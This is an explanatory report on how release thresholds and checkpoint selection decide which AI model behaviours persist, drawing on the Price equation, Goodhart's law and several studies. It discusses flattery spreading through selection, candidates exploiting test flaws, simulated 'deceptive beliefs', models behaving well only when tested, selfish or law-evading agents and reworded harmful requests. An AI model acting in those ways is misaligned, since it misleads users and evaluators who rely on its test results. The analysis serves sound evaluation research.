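# How evaluation metrics and release thresholds shape which model behaviours persist

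## How a candidate model is chosen for release

Evaluation metrics are the scores AI developers use to judge a model. A release threshold is the score a model must reach, or the failure rate it must stay under, before the developer puts it into use. Developers train many versions of a model and release few of them. The scores and thresholds largely determine which versions are released, and therefore which behaviours reach the public. A version chosen for its accurate answers also brings its tone and its errors, whether or not anyone measured them.

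The behaviour of a language model depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. During training, the developer periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint can be a candidate, which is a model under consideration for release or further use. The model now in service is the incumbent. Promotion is the decision to release a candidate, replace the incumbent with it, or build the next version on it. A promotion rule is the full procedure behind that decision, including human judgement. Engineers often call such a rule a gate. A candidate can also be a modified system that contains a model. In *AgentDevel* (2026), for example, the candidate is a revised blueprint for an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. The blueprint either becomes the next official version or is discarded.

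### One model's route to release

Two Microsoft teams describe a release decision from start to finish in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). The model is part of Copilot, a programming assistant, and proposes the next edit while a developer types. The teams first trained it to imitate 17,454 examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader marks each one pass or fail, and training adjusts the model's weights to make passing answers more likely.

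The teams ran a quick test of 19 cases on a checkpoint from every 100 training steps. If step 400 did well, they might then test every tenth step from 350 to 450. They ran promising checkpoints on four larger benchmarks, including a set of recorded editing sessions and a code-completion exercise scored by running the code. They gave the best of these checkpoints to human evaluators and to staff, who used them in their own work. Finally, they ran a randomised trial, usually for a week or more, in which a small fraction of users got either the candidate or the current model. If no candidate met the criteria, the teams returned to an earlier stage and changed the data, the training or the editor software.

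To pass the user trial, a candidate had to achieve its intended improvement without a statistically significant loss on any guardrail metric, such as how many suggestions users accepted or dismissed. The teams could still hold back a candidate that passed if the results were too uncertain or if staff had found a fault they thought unacceptable.

The teams needed that last provision. An early candidate completed its user trial with no significant loss on any guardrail, but staff who kept using it afterwards noticed that it sometimes wrote the right code in the wrong place, often a line or a few lines off. This fault had not shown up in the benchmarks or the trial. The teams wrote new training examples to correct it, ran a second round of reinforcement learning, and built the 19-case test from failures that staff had found.

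The model the teams released passed 18 of the 19 cases, while its predecessor had passed all 19. The failed case involved duplicated code, a fault the teams found in every checkpoint of the new model they evaluated. They judged its effect limited and accepted it in exchange for better code completion, with accuracy on multi-line gaps rising from 75.9% to 82.3%. In the user trial, the new model alone raised dismissals by 12.24%. The model combined with four changes to the editor software lowered them by 10.06%, and the teams released this combination. The 10.06% reduction is weak evidence because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the twelve metrics on the scorecard.

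Developers distinguish blocking tests, which stop a release if the model fails, from tracking tests, whose results they only record. The Copilot case shows that a test can be blocking at one stage of a project and not at another. The 19-case test screened out early checkpoints, but the final model was released despite failing one case. Response length was a target for improvement in the first phase of the project, but in the second phase it grew by about 21% and the release went ahead.

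### Forms of promotion rule

Most promotion rules combine a few simple forms. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed pass mark | The mark is 80%. A candidate with 81% passes; one with 79% fails. |
| No worse than the incumbent | The incumbent has 84% and the tolerance is 2 points. A candidate with 83% passes. |
| Best of k candidates | Four candidates score 78%, 80%, 83% and 79%. The third goes forward. |
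| Weighted total | Accuracy counts 0.7 and speed 0.3. A candidate with 90 and 50 totals 78 and beats one with 80 and 70, which totals 77. |
| Veto on any single failure | A candidate passes 19 tests of 20 and stays unreleased. |
| Human judgement over the rest | A candidate fails 1 test of 20. Reviewers call the failure minor and release it. |

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) distinguishes three versions of the rule that a candidate must be "no worse than the incumbent". Here, D is the measured difference between candidate and incumbent, ε is the loss the developer will tolerate, σ is the standard error of D, and z is a safety factor (1.645 for 95% confidence).

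- Plain comparison: promote if D ≥ −ε.
- No detected harm: promote if D + zσ ≥ −ε.
- Proof of non-inferiority: promote if D − zσ ≥ −ε.

If the candidate is really 20 points worse, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10, the no-detected-harm rule promotes it about 56% of the time, the plain comparison about 7%, and the non-inferiority rule less than 0.1%. Oddly, the no-detected-harm rule is also easier to pass when the test is smaller and noisier. But a strict rule can reject better candidates. When the three researchers tried their procedure on a public set of handwritten digits, it kept the incumbent in every run, even where the candidate's average accuracy had improved, because the test sets were too small to provide the evidence it required.

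Plain comparison makes more errors when the loss is closer to the tolerance. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated candidates 5 points worse than the incumbent, with a tolerance of 3 points. With between 20 and 200 test cases, plain comparison promoted 29.3% to 41.8% of them, and the paper's proposed statistical gate, which is more elaborate, still promoted 22.2% to 35.1%.

A weighted total and a veto can disagree about the same candidate. Zhang and colleagues construct an example with eight slices, a slice being a group of test cases such as one language or one kind of customer. The upgraded model gains 14 points on seven slices and loses 6 on the eighth. Its average rises by 11.5 points, so an equally weighted total favours it, while a veto that tolerates a loss of one point per slice turns it down. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which describes the training of a small model on problems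 of its own making, uses a veto of this sort. A candidate must pass four checks, and one of them forbids a drop of more than 5 percentage points on the held-out set of any earlier release. (A held-out set consists of test cases that played no part in training or in choosing between candidates.)

Human judgement can usually overrule the other forms. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes how the developers of a Tamil language model fixed their selection rule before their pilot runs and then found that no checkpoint satisfied it. Several late checkpoints in a row failed only one item, because they agreed when a user falsely claimed that the model had earlier called itself Gemma, the name of a Google model. The developers waived the item, and the first author chose the release checkpoint. The paper reports that the released model still has the fault.

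### A rule written down as a table

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a promotion rule with seven conditions. Verma worked with one or a few graphics processors at a time, so the thresholds are one practitioner's, not an industry standard, but few published rules are as explicit.

| Measure | Condition | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a held-out set | Beats the base model by more than chance variation between training runs | No promotion |
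| Size of the set | At least 500 cases | New evaluation |
| Base model's score | Comes from the same test script, never from a public leaderboard | Block |
| Entropy (how varied the model's choices of words are) | Above a floor set for that family of models | Further tests, no block on this ground alone |
| Reward variance (whether repeated attempts at a task still earn different marks) | Above zero on most tasks | Block if it has collapsed |
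| Drift from the reference model | Below a ceiling taken from earlier stable runs | Block if a gain in score comes with high drift |
| Malformed output | About 5% at most | Block |

The figure of 500 is based on sampling error. A score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points either way on 500 cases and 16.3 points on 36. Verma had learned this when a checkpoint scored 66.7% on a trivia benchmark with about 36 questions and 55.6% with 500.

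The first condition is far more expensive. Two training runs with identical settings end with different scores, because chance enters into training, and in Verma's experiments the standard deviation σ between runs was about 5 points. To detect a true gain of Δ with the customary error rates, a developer needs roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2σ² / Δ²

runs of each version. That is 16 runs for a gain of 5 points and 99 for a gain of 2. Almost nobody runs a hundred, as Verma admits, so most claims of a 2-point gain would fail this condition if developers took it literally.

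Low entropy blocks promotion only when reward variance has also collapsed and the held-out score has stopped moving, because some of Verma's runs kept improving on the held-out set while their entropy was low. Verma wants every threshold fixed before the run so that a team can't fit the rule to the result. This also gives an outside auditor something to check. Of the seven conditions, only the limit on malformed output concerns conduct. A candidate that had learned to flatter its users would pass unless the flattery lowered its score or affected one of the other measurements.

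### How developers compare checkpoints

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collects methods developers use to manage reinforcement learning runs and divides the acceptance of new versions into two problems. One is checkpoint selection, which takes place within a single run and does not always favour the newest checkpoint. One method ranks checkpoints by their scores on difficult training examples. This takes almost no extra computation because the scores already exist, but experiments are needed to show whether they predict performance on new cases. Another method tests checkpoints on separate tasks, stops the run after several declines in a row and keeps the best checkpoint so far.

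The other problem, change acceptance, involves comparing a proposed version with the current one. The survey describes a system that changes the software around a model but keeps the model itself fixed, so any difference in score must come from the software. It also covers work that counts newly failed cases separately from newly passed ones. If a candidate passes 12 cases that the current version failed but fails 8 that it passed, the total shows only a gain of 4. *AgentDevel* bases its release gate on the same kind of count. Once a developer accepts a version, later candidates are compared with it, so a "no worse than the incumbent" rule depends on what was accepted in earlier rounds.

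### Training, selection and persistence

Scores make a behaviour common in two different ways. In training, a score changes the weights. For each task in the first phase of reinforcement learning, the Copilot teams had the model write eight answers, and the grader gave each a mark R of 1 or 0. The update follows this expression:

∇J = E[ Σⱼ ∇ log π(yⱼ | x) · (Rⱼ − b) ]

Here π(yⱼ | x) is the probability that the model gives answer yⱼ to task x, and b is a baseline computed from the marks of all eight answers. If four answers pass and b is the average mark, 0.5, then each passing answer has a weight of +0.5 and becomes more probable, while each failing answer has a weight of −0.5 and becomes less probable. Anything else the passing answers have in common, such as a turn of phrase, also becomes more probable. If all eight answers get the same mark, the bracket is zero and the model learns nothing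 from the task.

Selection keeps or discards whole models without changing their weights. If four of ten candidates open their replies with a compliment and the highest scorer is one of the four, every user will get the compliment after that model is released, even if no grader ever rewarded it. Selection can only choose among the models that training has produced. The Copilot teams could not have removed the duplicated code by choosing another checkpoint, because every checkpoint they evaluated had it.

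Training and selection can also work against each other. Verma trained a search agent on a weighted sum of rewards for correctness, low cost and other qualities. The reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A developer who selected checkpoints by held-out accuracy would have rejected the later ones. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) strictly separates retraining from promotion in systems that detect network intrusions. Each alarm triggers retraining, with all the labels and computing that requires, and a gate then determines whether the new candidate replaces the current model.

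In this report, a behaviour persists if it survives promotion and carries over into later models. Behaviours can carry over through inherited weights. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, each stage of reinforcement learning started from the checkpoint selected in the previous stage, and *The Frontier Must Grow* requires any replacement for the current champion to be trained from that champion. Behaviours can also carry over through training data. The Copilot teams used their strongest checkpoint to write follow-up edits, then used the edits that passed validity checks as training examples for later models.

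A release rule favours a behaviour if a candidate with it is more likely to be promoted than an otherwise identical candidate without it. The rule penalises the behaviour if the candidate with it is less likely to be promoted, and ignores it if the chances are equal. Copilot's rule came close to ignoring misplaced insertions while no benchmark or user trial registered them, and began to penalise them when the 19-case test was added. A candidate can be promoted despite a penalty, as the duplicated code shows. A rule can also favour a behaviour unintentionally. One of Copilot's guardrails counts the characters that users accept and keep, so a model can score higher by writing longer suggestions, even if users keep no larger share of what they accept.

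## What choosing by score does to behaviours the score does not measure

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes what happens to a population when some members leave successors and others do not. George Price derived it for genes, then extended it to anything with predecessors and successors. It fits AI development well because developers keep some candidates, discard the rest and build the next version on what they kept.

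Let z be the amount of some behaviour in a candidate, such as the percentage of its replies that flatter the user. Let w be the number of new versions the developer builds on that candidate, which biologists call its fitness. Let Δz be the difference in the behaviour between the candidate and the versions built on it. The Price equation is

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean(w) + E(w Δz) / mean(w)

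Here E is an average over all the candidates, including rejected ones, and the covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when candidates with more of the behaviour have more successors. The proof starts from the average in the new generation, which is E(w(z + Δz)) / mean(w) because each candidate counts once for every version built on it. Subtracting the old average E(z) gives the equation, since Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − mean(w)E(z).

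Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the first term selection and the second transmission. For models, selection is the effect of which candidates the developer keeps. Transmission is the change that occurs when the developer makes the next version from them, for example by further training.

Suppose four candidates flatter in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of their replies, an average of 25%. The last two score highest, and the developer builds one new version on each. Then w is 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. The covariance is 5, so the selection term is 5 / 0.5 = 10 points. Further training lowers flattery by 6 points in one new version and by 18 in the other, so the transmission term is −12 points. Average flattery falls from 25% to 23%, although selection alone would have raised it to 35%.

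Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated the same conflict with 1,000 singers who learn songs from the previous generation. Singers with more complex songs attracted more learners, but the learners forgot the unusual passages and replaced them with more obvious ones, so the songs became simpler over 20 generations. Nettle got almost the same curve in two other simulations, one in which learners preferred simple songs and copied them faithfully, and one in which they chose teachers at random and copied them badly. The spread of a behaviour from one model version to the next is therefore poor evidence that the promotion rule favours it. To separate the effect of selection from the effect of changes in copying, an investigator needs to know how the rejected candidates behaved.

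The equation is an identity and makes no predictions. Critics have therefore called it vacuous, like the footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that the remark is useful to someone who doesn't yet know the aim of the game, and that the equation likewise defines selection. The equation also shows that selection cannot act on a fault that all candidates have to the same degree. The covariance equals the variance of the behaviour multiplied by the slope of fitness against it, so when the variance is zero, the selection term is too. The duplicated code in every Copilot checkpoint was close to such a case.

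### Behaviours unrelated to the score, and behaviours tied to it

If four of ten candidates flatter their users and flattery has no bearing on the score, each candidate is equally likely to come first, so the winner has a 40% chance of being one that flatters. Over many such releases, selection leaves the rate of flattery at 40%. But if the developer builds every later candidate on a single winner, chance decides whether that winner flatters, and the result persists in the later models.

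A behaviour that correlates with the score moves with it. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten candidates lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected change in a behaviour that varies in the same way is

1.54 × r × σ

where r is its correlation with the score and σ its standard deviation among the candidates. If flattery has a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of 0.3 with the score, one round of choosing the best of ten raises it by about 2.3 points. Five rounds raise it by about 11.5 points, provided that each new set of candidates inherits the winner's level and varies as much as the last. All this requires is that whatever makes a candidate score well also tends to make it flatter.

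### A market that charged only for length

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced such a change experimentally in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They had twenty agents work on arithmetic problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question.

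Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. Its replacement got a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did the rewriting, and it was told to vary the prompt but was given no information about the market. The agents didn't know the rules either and had no feedback or memory, so they could not have planned their conduct. A third, neutral condition had no money, and the researchers removed two agents at random each round. They ran each condition ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

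| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Token market | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

The token market's payment rules favoured short answers. An agent breaks even at 100 tokens, and one that used the initial average of 309 would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth. The surviving prompts contained instructions to be "a silent calculator" and to show no reasoning. Language models make more mistakes in long multiplication when they don't write out their working, so accuracy fell sharply as answers got shorter. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

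Pilgrim and colleagues call accuracy and token use correlated traits, an idea they take from a 1983 paper by Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold on measuring selection on correlated characters. Multiple regression makes the idea exact. With accuracy as z and token use as y,

Cov(w, z) = b₁ Var(z) + b₂ Cov(y, z)

where b₁ is the slope of fitness against accuracy among agents with equal token use, and b₂ the slope against token use among agents with equal accuracy. The token market ignored accuracy, so b₁ should be near zero. It punished length, so b₂ was negative. Across all 1,751 agents the correlation between the two traits was 0.82, and it was nearly as high in the neutral condition, so selection had not created it. The product b₂ Cov(y, z) is negative, and accuracy falls.

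Accuracy rose in the neutral condition, where there was no selection. The rise was not statistically significant, but it may be a transmission effect, since the rewriting model may tend to make prompts more elaborate. The accuracy market ended with significantly higher accuracy than the neutral condition but not significantly higher token use, so selection may not have caused its longer answers. The collapse of accuracy in the token market is much firmer evidence that selection affects behaviour the score does not measure, because accuracy rose, if anything, in the neutral condition.

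The experiment used one model and one kind of task, which the researchers chose because they already knew that written working improves accuracy in it. They also adjusted some settings in a pilot. They showed that pressure on a measured trait can ruin an unmeasured one even when no agent has a motive to cut corners. How often this happens in real promotion decisions depends on which traits occur together in real candidates, and developers can't always guess that in advance. Many customers would also notice wrong sums, but the token market had no such check.

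### Choosing the best of ten when candidates can exploit the test

In the token market the price measured length correctly. A score can also be wrong about the very thing it is meant to measure. Suppose that

score = quality + test exploitation + noise

where the three parts are independent, follow bell curves and have standard deviations of 2, 1 and 1. Test exploitation means points won through a flaw in the test. Variances add, so the score has a variance of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and a standard deviation of 2.45. The best of ten candidates scores on average 1.54 × 2.45 = 3.77 above the mean. Each part contributes to this gain in proportion to its variance, so quality supplies four sixths of it, or 2.51.

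Now let the candidates differ more in how far they exploit the test, with a standard deviation of 3 and everything else unchanged.

| Average gain from taking the best of ten | Spread of exploitation 1 | Spread of exploitation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 3.77 | 5.76 |
| Quality | 2.51 | 1.65 |
| Exploitation | 0.63 | 3.70 |
| Noise | 0.63 | 0.41 |

A developer who saw only the scores would think the second selection was more successful, even though it improves quality by a third less. Fresh test cases would expose the noise, which can build up when developers select repeatedly on one test, but they would not expose the exploitation if they had the same flaw.

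*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the general rule that, when errors are independent, the real share of the gain is the square of the correlation between score and quality. That share is 67% in the first case and 29% in the second, however many candidates the developer tries. With 100 candidates, the quality gain in the second case rises from 1.65 to 2.68, while the gain from exploitation rises from 3.70 to about 6.03. More selection still improves quality somewhat here, but this depends on the bell curves.

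### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Today people usually phrase this as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four variants.

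The table above shows the regressional variant, in which anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of reasoning agents, describes this variant as the easiest to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. A developer who knew the variances in the first case would count only two thirds of any score gain as real. The same correction would be badly wrong in the second case, and the developer couldn't tell from scores alone which case applies.

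In the extremal variant, strong selection reaches candidates so unusual that the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a small example. A model gives one of three answers:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
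| Exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Score and quality have a correlation of 0.88 over the model's ordinary answers, but the worst answer, an exploit, gets the highest score. If someone draws ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, they keep the exploit 18% of the time, and average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.81. With a hundred draws, they keep the exploit 87% of the time, and average quality falls to 0.47. A test with only ten draws would not have revealed that heavier selection lowers quality.

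In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, whoever uses a measure acts in a way that breaks its link with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so an automatic grader may learn to reward length. Choosing answers by that grader's score then yields longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial variant, an agent with its own goals breaks the link, as a model would if it behaved well only when it recognised a test.

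How much harm selection can do depends largely on how common extreme errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Large errors become rare very quickly if the error follows a bell curve, but the tail is much heavier when a few candidates find an exploit that gives them a huge score.

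Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to scores whose error depends on the quality being measured. When quality and error both follow bell curves and quality varies more than error, quality continues to rise with the score, even though the correlation between them falls towards zero among the highest scorers. They call this case benign. In their harmful case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where quality is lowest. Expected quality among candidates who score above m then shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b describes the tail. With b = 3, doubling m cuts expected quality to a quarter. They constructed this dependence to show that the collapse is possible, and they leave measuring the tails of real metrics to future work.

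### Tests of conduct over many generations

These results concern a single round of selection, whereas *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) follows populations of simulated models through repeated tests. Each model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers. The alignment signal is the belief's effect on the model's score in a test of conduct, and the true value is the good or harm the belief does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative, though the term does not imply an intention to deceive.

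Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score F is their average signal, weighted by how strongly each is activated. A model's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(βF), so a higher β means stronger selection. If signal and value follow bell curves centred on zero, with correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

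This gives a quarter when the test is unrelated to true value (ρ = 0), a sixth at ρ = 0.5, a tenth at ρ = 0.8 and none at ρ = 1.

In the simplest simulation, selection raised the share of deceptive beliefs from 0.25 to 0.347 when the test was worthless (ρ = 0), because it removed beliefs that scored badly and kept harmful ones that scored well. When the test was perfect (ρ = 1), the share was zero. Average true value ranged from −0.028 to 0.398 between these extremes, but final test scores stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43, so someone who saw only the scores could not have told a worthless test from a perfect one. Stronger selection mainly made the population settle sooner.

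Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs had the same average signal, 0.7, but average values of 0.7 and −0.7 respectively. Neutral beliefs had a signal of 0.2 and a value of 0.1. When the deceptive cluster supplied a tenth of the initial beliefs, the final deceptive ratio was 0.318. Eicher finds this troubling, but it does not show that deception tripled, because the final ratio counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative value. Some beliefs from the neutral and even the benign cluster fit that description from the start. A firmer conclusion is that this test can remove neutral beliefs but cannot separate benign from deceptive ones.

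Random changes between generations, which Eicher calls mutation, added variation for selection to act on. Under strong selection, they raised test scores from 0.698 to 0.962, but average true value stayed slightly below zero.

Changing the test had mixed results. When evaluators added questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs, average true value fell by 0.060. When the correlation between signal and value improved over time, the deceptive ratio fell by 0.044, but test scores also fell, and the gain in true value narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining both changes with mutation worked best, with true value rising by 0.122 and the deceptive ratio falling by 0.087. Eicher concludes that test scores improved too, but the paper's results show no significant change in them. Eicher did not test the three elements in pairs, so the experiment can't show whether all three are necessary.

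The simulation contains no language models, and all its evaluators are alike. Its beliefs act independently, their effects add up, and their values are mostly fixed at the start. As Eicher acknowledges, it follows almost directly from this set-up that a test more closely tied to true value leaves fewer harmful beliefs. The numbers can't be used as forecasts because nobody knows ρ for a real test of conduct.

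### Whether selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, draws a much larger conclusion from the same theory. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds propagate more than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions because companies will adapt models to many purposes, build new models on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. He expects competition between companies and between states to weaken human control over the process, and he argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He therefore concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

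Hendrycks gives the example of two business agents, one ordered never to break the law and the other ordered not to get caught. The second has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and rivals will copy it. Hendrycks presents the scenario around this example as speculative.

In this argument, *selfish* behaviour means behaviour that helps a system propagate its own information, often at others' expense. It requires no selfish intent. Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly in this sense. This broad definition makes the argument easier to accept but its conclusion less alarming. If selfish behaviour is roughly whatever spreads, selection favours it almost by definition, but it remains to be shown that what spreads will be deceit or a drive for power.

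The main objection is that developers and customers do the selecting, and they select for usefulness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which draws on work by Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, argues that animals evolved a drive for domination because they competed for resources, and that nothing comparable shapes AI. It argues that selection for usefulness should produce submissive, even sycophantic systems, and warns that these will reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs. The dispute continued in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where Boudry described AI as domesticated and not yet a Darwinian threat. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry replied that the threat was too grave to leave to intuition.

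The Price equation can't settle this. It shows that selection will change any trait that covaries with fitness, but whether the covariance is positive or negative for deceit or power-seeking depends on the particular market and promotion rules. People can select for docility, as the objection says, and they can also retrain a model between versions, which gives them far more control over which traits are passed on than exists in nature. But the objection holds only if people can recognise usefulness. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that might spread. A sycophantic model is a mild example, and the token market is a more extreme one, in which buyers paid for answers and the agents that prospered gave wrong ones cheaply. Who is right therefore depends largely on how well those who choose between models can tell good work from work that only looks good, and on whether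 competition leaves them time to check.

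## What a release threshold lets through, and why old faults pass again

A promotion rule can penalise a fault only if the fault shows up in testing. Suppose a fault appears in a proportion p of a model's conversations, and the developer runs n independent tests that resemble real use. The probability that no test shows the fault is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests. If the model then holds 10 million conversations, users will encounter the fault about 10,000 times. Testing several candidates makes it more likely that one will pass without a failure. If five candidates all have the fault at this rate and each takes 1,000 fresh tests, there is a 90% chance that at least one shows no failures, but choosing that one does not make the fault any rarer.

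A clean record does limit how common a fault can be. The highest rate that would still produce n clean tests 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the fault rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the 95% upper bound), which would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million conversations. To show at the same confidence level that a fault occurs less than once in a million conversations, a developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure. Thresholds that permit some failures are also uncertain. If the limit is 10 failures in 1,000 tests, a candidate with a true failure rate of 1.2% passes about 35% of the time.

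These figures assume a grader that catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the one-in-1,000 fault escapes 1,000 tests 61% of the time. Many developers use a language model as the grader, and its mistakes are hard to see from its output. *AGO AI Quality Gate* reports how two models scored pairs of answers, one supported by the source documents and one not. GPT-4.1-nano scored the supported answer higher about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4o did so 78% of the time. GPT-4.1-nano still made no formatting errors and gave plausible explanations for its scores. GPT-4o's figure ranged from 62% to 88% across twelve sets of questions, so a grader that works on one subject may fail on another.

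The bound also covers only conditions like those of the test. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured how often small open models assist with harmful requests. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the requests in their original wording and 91.5% in the most effective rewording they tried. Qwen3-1.7B, with the same weights, gave unsafe answers to 31.7% of requests with its reasoning mode off and 40.8% with it on.

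Whether a model passes can also depend on how missing answers are counted. On one benchmark, VibeThinker-3B produced a final answer to only 63.8% of the prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting every missing answer as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%. With a limit of 15%, the model would pass only if missing answers were counted this way. Latif and colleagues point out that a missing answer is not a refusal.

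### Faults that the candidate and the incumbent share

Some release rules reject a candidate only if it is worse than the incumbent. If both flatter users in 8% of replies, the candidate passes. A larger test doesn't help, since it only confirms that the two are equally bad. Counting newly failed cases, as *AgentDevel* does, doesn't help either, because cases that both models fail aren't counted. To block the fault, the developer needs a limit that doesn't depend on the incumbent, such as a maximum of 2% of replies.

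Developers sometimes apply relative standards even to conduct they forbid. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a customer-service system for food delivery in which a cheaper in-house model is meant to replace GPT-5.4. They count the replacement as successful only if it commits hard violations, such as prohibited actions, no more often than GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 took a prohibited action in 1% of conversations, the new model could do so just as often. This standard is the project's goal, and they use a different rule for individual updates.

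Developers can track shared faults outside the comparison. *GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that repeatedly edits an agent's instructions, rules and stored notes while the model stays fixed. Before each round of edits, the system ranks the requirements on its checklists. In the simplest case, a requirement that the last edit broke gets a priority of 2, one that the agent failed before and after the edit gets 1, and one that it now meets gets 0. An old fault can therefore still prompt a repair, even though the promotion rule won't reject a candidate for keeping it.

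### Small losses over many releases

Many rules let a candidate be slightly worse than the incumbent, partly because small differences are hard to measure. Suppose the tolerance is 1 point and the first incumbent scores 84%. If every new version is 1 point worse than the one it replaces, all of them pass, and the tenth new version scores 74%.

That is the worst case. If the true changes between versions follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the developer measures them exactly, the accepted versions gain about 1 point each on average. For the score to keep falling, something has to lower the candidates' scores every time. For example, a developer who wants each version to be cheaper to run may give up a little accuracy in every release.

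Comparing each candidate with a fixed early version would catch this decline, but it would miss the loss of gains made since that version. The published training stages of OLMo 3, an open family of models, show how large such a loss can be. On one benchmark, Latif and colleagues found that the base model gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of harmful requests. The rate fell to 4.8% after training on example answers, then rose to 9.8% after two further stages. The final version looks much safer than the base model, but its rate is about twice that of the earlier stage. To prevent both kinds of loss, a developer has to compare candidates with both the fixed early version and the best earlier one.

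A series of accepted changes can also produce almost no overall improvement. In *Regimes*, Nakajima (2026) tested a program that repeatedly modifies an agent for answering questions about long chat histories. A language model writes a patch, such as a new instruction for the agent. If the patch passes some preliminary checks, the program keeps it unless the agent's accuracy on 100 held-out questions falls. In four of five runs, the final agent was 5 to 10 points more accurate than the original. In the other run, the program kept six patches, but accuracy began at 78%, reached 85% and ended at 79%.

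Five of the six patches changed the agent's instructions, with recorded gains of 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points. According to Nakajima, each figure compares the agent with and without the latest patch, and the gains did not add up because later patches reworked questions that earlier ones had already fixed. But the program may instead have compared each version with the original agent. The last patch is recorded as fixing 7 answers and breaking 6, which is exactly the difference between the final agent and the original, and the most successful run shows the same match. If each version was compared with the original, a patch could wipe out a 9-point gain and still pass, because the agent would be no worse than at the start.

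On either explanation, the threshold was too low for such a small test. The first and last agents in these runs differed on about 12 answers, and a patch that changes 12 answers at random has a 61% chance of at least matching the previous score. Nakajima suggests that the program could require a gain of about 2 points and stop when gains level off, but has not tested either change. The higher threshold alone would still let the random patch through 39% of the time.

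In another run, a patch fixed 10 answers but broke 2 that had been correct. The patch told the agent to use the most recent value in questions about updated facts. When someone asked how many times they had worn a pair of shoes, the agent should have added up the occasions, but the instruction pushed it towards the latest figure.

### How often worse candidates pass

*AGO AI Quality Gate* reports simulations in which plain comparison often promoted candidates 5 points worse than the incumbent. The simulations also show how many good candidates a developer must delay to prevent such errors.

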